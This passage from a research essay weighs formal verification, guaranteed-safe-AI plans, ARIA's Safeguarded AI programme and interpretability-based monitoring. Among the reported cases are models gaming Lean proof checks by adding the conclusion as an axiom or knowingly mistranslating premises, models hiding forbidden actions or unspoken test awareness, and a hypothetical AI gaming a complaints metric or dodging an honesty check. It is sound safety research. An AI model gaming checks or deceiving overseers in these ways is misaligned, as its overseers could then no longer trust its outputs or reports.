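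The accuracy figures that Chang and colleagues give for continuous methods should also be read with caution. They cite earlier work in which CODI scores only 7.3% on GSM8K-Aug with a 4-billion-parameter model, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe got 56.0% from CODI with a model a quarter of that size. The 7.3% therefore looks like the result of a failed training run rather than a limit of continuous reasoning, though Discrete Latent Reasoning may well be better than continuous methods on the same model.

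None of these studies trained the same model with discrete and continuous traces and ran the same interpretability tests on both. The best evidence for readable steps in unwritten reasoning currently comes from continuous vectors, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked hundreds of problems and predicted how the vectors would respond to changes. The evidence for learned discrete tokens consists of word counts, shuffling experiments and a few decoded examples.

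### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof languages take a different approach to discrete reasoning, since people fix the symbols and rules in advance. In Lean, every statement has an exact syntax, and a program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Suppose we have two premises:

$$h_1: \forall x\,(\mathrm{Dog}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Barks}(x)), \qquad h_2: \mathrm{Dog}(\mathrm{Rex}).$$

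To prove that Rex barks, we apply $h_1$ to Rex and $h_2$. The kernel substitutes Rex for $x$, which turns $h_1$ into "if Rex is a dog, then Rex barks". It then checks that $h_2$ is exactly the condition "Rex is a dog", and accepts the conclusion. The same rule works for any name and any two properties. These symbols have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, and the kernel's steps depend on that structure.

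The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who or what wrote it. The Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would be just as secure if the model had found the argument by luck, and its security doesn't depend on whether anyone can interpret the model's hidden states.

For the same reason, the check does not show how the model found the proof or what its aims are. A model that intended to deceive people about another matter could produce the same file. The model's chain of thought could be full of mistakes that it later corrected, or could leave out the idea that led to the proof. The kernel verifies the finished proof, which is valuable when the proof is all we need, and some safety proposals rely on checked outputs of this kind.

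### Valid proofs of mistranslated questions

The kernel also cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. For the Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians have to check that the definitions in the file describe the fluid equations they care about. This is the same grounding problem as with the car that had correct rules but output "red light" for a pedestrian.

Mathematicians can at least build on a shared library of definitions. Questions in everyday language usually have no such library, so a model has to invent the predicates and write the premises as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether models exploit this freedom. For example, a model that can't prove that Rex barks could add "Rex barks" as a third axiom, and the proof would then take one step.

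The researchers gave 303 logic problems to two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem states some premises in English and asks whether a conclusion follows. When the models wrote the Lean translation and the proof together, 87% to 99% of their files passed Lean's checks. In some tests, the researchers told the models which answer to prove, whether or not it was right. In others, they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

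The models mostly didn't cheat. When told to prove a particular answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. Kim and colleagues used another language model to examine 124 wrong answers with valid proofs, and it classified 95 as coming from faithful translations. Unfaithful translations accounted for 17 of the 49 errors made after the hint and 12 of the other 75. Some of the remaining errors came from the test, because a few problems had contradictory premises, from which one can prove anything.

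Splitting the work into two stages made the results worse. The models first wrote the axioms and the statement to prove, then had to prove the statement without changing what they had written. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. On one of the two sets of problems, 71% of GPT-5's definite answers were correct, compared with 94% when it did the work in a single pass.

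A simple program can catch added axioms by comparing the two files. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to find because it made them in the translation, so the two files matched. In one problem, the conclusion followed only if the model added a rule connecting the place where someone won to the event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated a premise about the place as if it were about the event. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but it used the reading anyway. GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly, could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then reported the answer as uncertain.

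Another problem mentioned a design by Max, which DeepSeek-R1 translated using a predicate called "Adores". Lean accepted the proof, and the language model that judged the translations missed the change. The change was visible in the chain of thought, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it had interpreted the phrase as designs adored by Max. But in the same chain of thought, it concluded that the answer was uncertain, and it then answered "true" when the correct answer was "false".

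## What discrete internals would add to alignment by verification

A proof based on a mistranslated logic puzzle does little damage. But if people relied on proofs to keep a powerful AI safe, they would need to prove a claim about harm, using premises that describe the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen co-authors laid out such a plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and it doesn't depend on interpreting the AI's internals.

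### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The plan has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI schedules the pump that drains a tank at a waterworks. The tank holds 100 cubic metres and now contains 75. In the world model, 2 to 5 cubic metres flow in every hour, and nothing flows out while the pump is off. The specification is that the tank must not overflow. If the AI proposes switching the pump off for four hours, the verifier calculates the highest possible level, 75 + 4 × 5 = 95, and approves the plan. It rejects a plan for six hours because the level could reach 105. Anyone can repeat this calculation, so it serves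 as the certificate.

Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, as in the aircraft example. Overflowing is an outcome, so the verifier can't determine from the command "pump off" alone whether it will happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker certificates, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. They rank verifiers from 0 (no guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to follow) and consider only the top three levels strong. A checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm the proof, so people don't have to understand it.

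### Three places for symbols

Readable symbols would help most in the world model. A certificate is worthless if the world model is wrong, so Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to inspect it. They place a trained black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale for world models and causal models that experts have fully audited much higher. Language models could write these models as programs, as Delgrange also suggests. A world model has to be understandable, but discreteness is only one possible way to help with that. The model of the tank is easy to inspect even though the water level varies continuously.

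Engineers could also make the AI's policy symbolic by turning what a network has learned into ordinary code, which they could then verify. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as a useful addition to their own approach, or as an alternative when it doesn't use a separate world model. They suspect it is often harder. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than any program that plays chess well.

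The remaining place for a codebook is the main model's reasoning. The plan does not require one there, because an AI can stay uninterpretable if the verifier can show that its output is safe. Discretising the main model therefore matters mostly for properties that nobody can check from outputs and a world model, such as whether the AI is lying.

### Could a readable system be powerful?

Some researchers expect capable AI to store its knowledge in a form that people can inspect. Eric Drexler describes "quasilinguistic neural representations", which are graphs that use vectors in place of words and links in place of grammar. Separate units with separate meanings should be easier to interpret than one large hidden state, and people could correct a mistake by editing an entry in a store that many AI systems share. Drexler concedes that, at worst, we might recognise that an entry is about stars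 without understanding what information about them it contains. His proposal relies more on structure than on discreteness, since the vectors remain continuous.

Thane Ruthenis hopes for a standalone world model written in a symbolic language and organised so a reader can find specific information quickly. It would contain enough knowledge to help solve alignment, and reading it would be like studying a vast codebase and a textbook of new physics.

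Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) include a more modest version in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants. They call it "verifiable program synthesis", which means distilling part of what a network has learned into formally verified code. They expect the code to lack some of the network's abilities. For example, a physicist can program a method for steering a rocket but not the method by which they recognise their own mother. This loss may be an advantage for safety, because the verified system can do less.

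Sceptics doubt that anything so powerful would be readable. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex too, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that does the job. A powerful symbolic system would therefore be very long in any language. The best reply is that Wikipedia is also very long, and people use it without holding it all in their heads. That works for looking things up, but it is less reassuring for a proof that no plan leads to disaster, which may depend on thousands of entries at once. Training also doesn't reliably produce well-organised programs, as Friedman and colleagues' 713-line program for reversing short strings shows.

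Another doubt is whether a company with a new architecture could catch up with developers that have far more money. It might not need to overtake them, because they might adopt its method if it could show that the method works and causes only a modest delay. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid much of this problem by leaving the main model as it is. They also argue that verification would get cheaper with use, because developers could reuse specifications and tools for each new system, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing every time.

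The hardest objection is that symbols don't come with built-in meanings, as Wentworth argued using the example of sprinklers and rain. Dividing a system into modules helps little if nobody knows what the messages between them mean. Defenders of engineered systems answer that experiments and a better theory of how training shapes concepts could justify confidence in the symbols without reverse-engineering the network. That theory would have to be very good, because even the driving rule with two concepts had 27 interpretations that fit every decision.

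### What became of Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple had a chance to put the plan into practice as the first director of a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* records how the programme changed.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, describes the two aims of the original thesis of early 2024. The first was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use that result to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's output before anyone acts on it. The work was divided into mathematical tools, AI systems trained to use them, and applications.

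In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to train its own specialised AI and moved the £18 million set aside for this to the tools. It later cancelled a planned funding call for systems in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main application. Nora Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA adds that the original plan had wrongly assumed high-risk AI might not be made openly available.

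The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce software, hardware designs and control systems with proofs of correctness. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. Few systems have such proofs because producing them has taken so much labour, which AI may reduce.

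Like Lean proofs, these are about what an AI makes rather than how it thinks, and the programme doesn't favour discrete systems even as things to prove facts about. Ammann wants tools that no longer assume a system's states are finite in number or discrete. One method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state, such as the squared distance between a power grid's frequency and its target. If we can prove that this number falls by at least a tenth at every step, we know the frequency must approach the target without having to list the states. A neural network can search for a suitable function, and a small trusted program can check it.

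ARIA changed course because of speed and politics, not because an attempt to verify a network's internals failed, so the change is only indirect evidence about discretised models. But the new thesis shows that when AI takes over the search for proofs, the hard part becomes checking the specifications and assumptions. People still have to do this, and Ammann makes it a research area of its own. She also says that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, so the programme can't ignore alignment.

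### Monitoring without a complete account

A proof about an AI's software doesn't reveal what the AI is trying to do. One way to find out would be to explain all of its internal mechanisms, which was the long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

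A complete account had proved difficult, and usable tools had become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text works well enough for Anthropic to use it in monitors, but not well enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

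*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) shows how such a translation can work. One language model describes a hidden state in words, and another reconstructs the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods.

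The descriptions are in ordinary words, unlike the codes in most codebooks, but the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions. Like Liu's symbols for the video model, they also aren't part of the computation they describe, so an investigator can use them to decide what to check but can't treat them as proof.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an image network that shaped early interpretability research. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and believes it extends to most neurons in much larger models. If that is right, people may not need to force symbols on a network to read it, though they would still need a way to prove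 things about it.

### Defining harm and checking the world model

Engineers would still have to specify what to prove, whatever format the model's internals took. Suppose the waterworks AI also answers customers' questions and must never give harmful advice. Advice to drink more water is harmless for most people but dangerous for some patients with kidney failure, so a formal definition of harm would need detailed facts about the listener. People also disagree about borderline cases.

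An engineer could use a substitute that is easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. A capable AI might then reduce complaints by making the complaints form hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, and warn that a specification may have to be very accurate if a strong planner will optimise against it. They also consider letting a neural network recognise harm inside an otherwise logical specification. This has the same problem as the car's "pedestrian" detector, because the proof would be only as good as the network's classification of harm.

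Sometimes it helps to specify the behaviour of the whole system. A collision between a car and a person can be defined mathematically, even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The proof still depends on an accurate world model. If a storm sends 8 cubic metres of water an hour into the tank, the approved four-hour plan ends with 75 + 4 × 8 = 107 cubic metres, and the tank overflows even though the certificate is correct.

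Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error probability of 0.001 per hour, this guarantees about 85% for a week but only 0.02% for a year. The true figures may be much better, since many errors do no harm, but the proof doesn't show this. Someone also has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from observations, and the discrete models that Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez learned had error bounds too loose to be useful.

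A good record of predictions isn't enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, points out that errors can enter through sensors, memory, planning or later updates and still lead to unsafe decisions.

An obvious objection to the plan is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI could pose the most worrying dangers only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The first reply is convincing. The second shows that an accurate model could exist, but it might exist only in the AI's own weights, where nobody can audit it. As a precaution, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend comparing the model's predictions with events while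 the system runs, and handing control to a simpler backup if the two diverge.

### "Never issue this command"

Some properties are easy to specify. Suppose the waterworks accepts a short list of commands, one of which opens a bypass valve and releases untreated water. An engineer can block this command with a filter between the AI and the machinery. The proof that the filter works covers a few lines of code and holds for any AI behind the filter, so discretising the AI would add nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest near-term projects of this kind, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

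If the controller drives the valve directly, with no room for a filter, the proof has to cover the controller. Discretisation can help a lot here. A controller like those of Hudák and colleagues, with three memory states and, say, 1,000 possible observations, has 3,000 table entries, and a computer can instantly confirm that none of them contains the command.

The task gets harder if the AI can also write scripts and send messages, because it could write a script to open the valve or ask a technician to open it. The specification then has to be "never cause the bypass to open", and the world model has to include scripts and technicians. If the AI had an internal code that reliably stood for the bypass, a monitor could flag any plan that used that code. That would be a useful warning, but a proof would still depend on the world model including every way the AI could cause the bypass to open.

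### "Do not deceive"

Suppose an operator asks whether the filters are working. The sensors show that they have failed, but the AI answers that they are fine. Comparing the answer with the facts doesn't show whether the AI knew about the failure and lied, or misread the sensors. Tegmark and colleagues note that interpretability can sometimes show what a model takes to be true. Where it can't, they call honesty "operationally undefined".

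A discretised model might provide the missing definition. Suppose code 88 is active whenever the AI has concluded that the filters have failed. The specification could then be that the AI never writes "the filters are working" while code 88 is active. This is a precise statement about the network, and a verifier might prove it if the network is small enough. An auditor could also switch the code on and see whether the answer changes, without first choosing an alignment map.

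The proof would be about honesty only if code 88 represented the AI's own belief. The code might also be active when the AI reads somebody else's claim or considers what would happen if the filters failed. In other contexts, a different combination of codes might represent the belief. Training the AI to obey the rule could make this worse, because the AI could comply by no longer activating code 88 when it lies. The rule would then be provably true of a model that still deceives people. Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect on written reasoning, where the model mentioned its shortcuts less but didn't stop taking them.

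Even a perfect code for belief would not prevent misleading answers. The AI could truthfully answer that the filters passed their last inspection and leave the operator to draw the wrong conclusion. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover what the operator comes to believe, so the world model would have to include the operator. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead, as the model of the tank does for inflows. That can work for keeping a robot away from people who might step in any direction. But if the operator might draw any conclusion from any sentence, the verifier would have to reject every answer, including honest ones.
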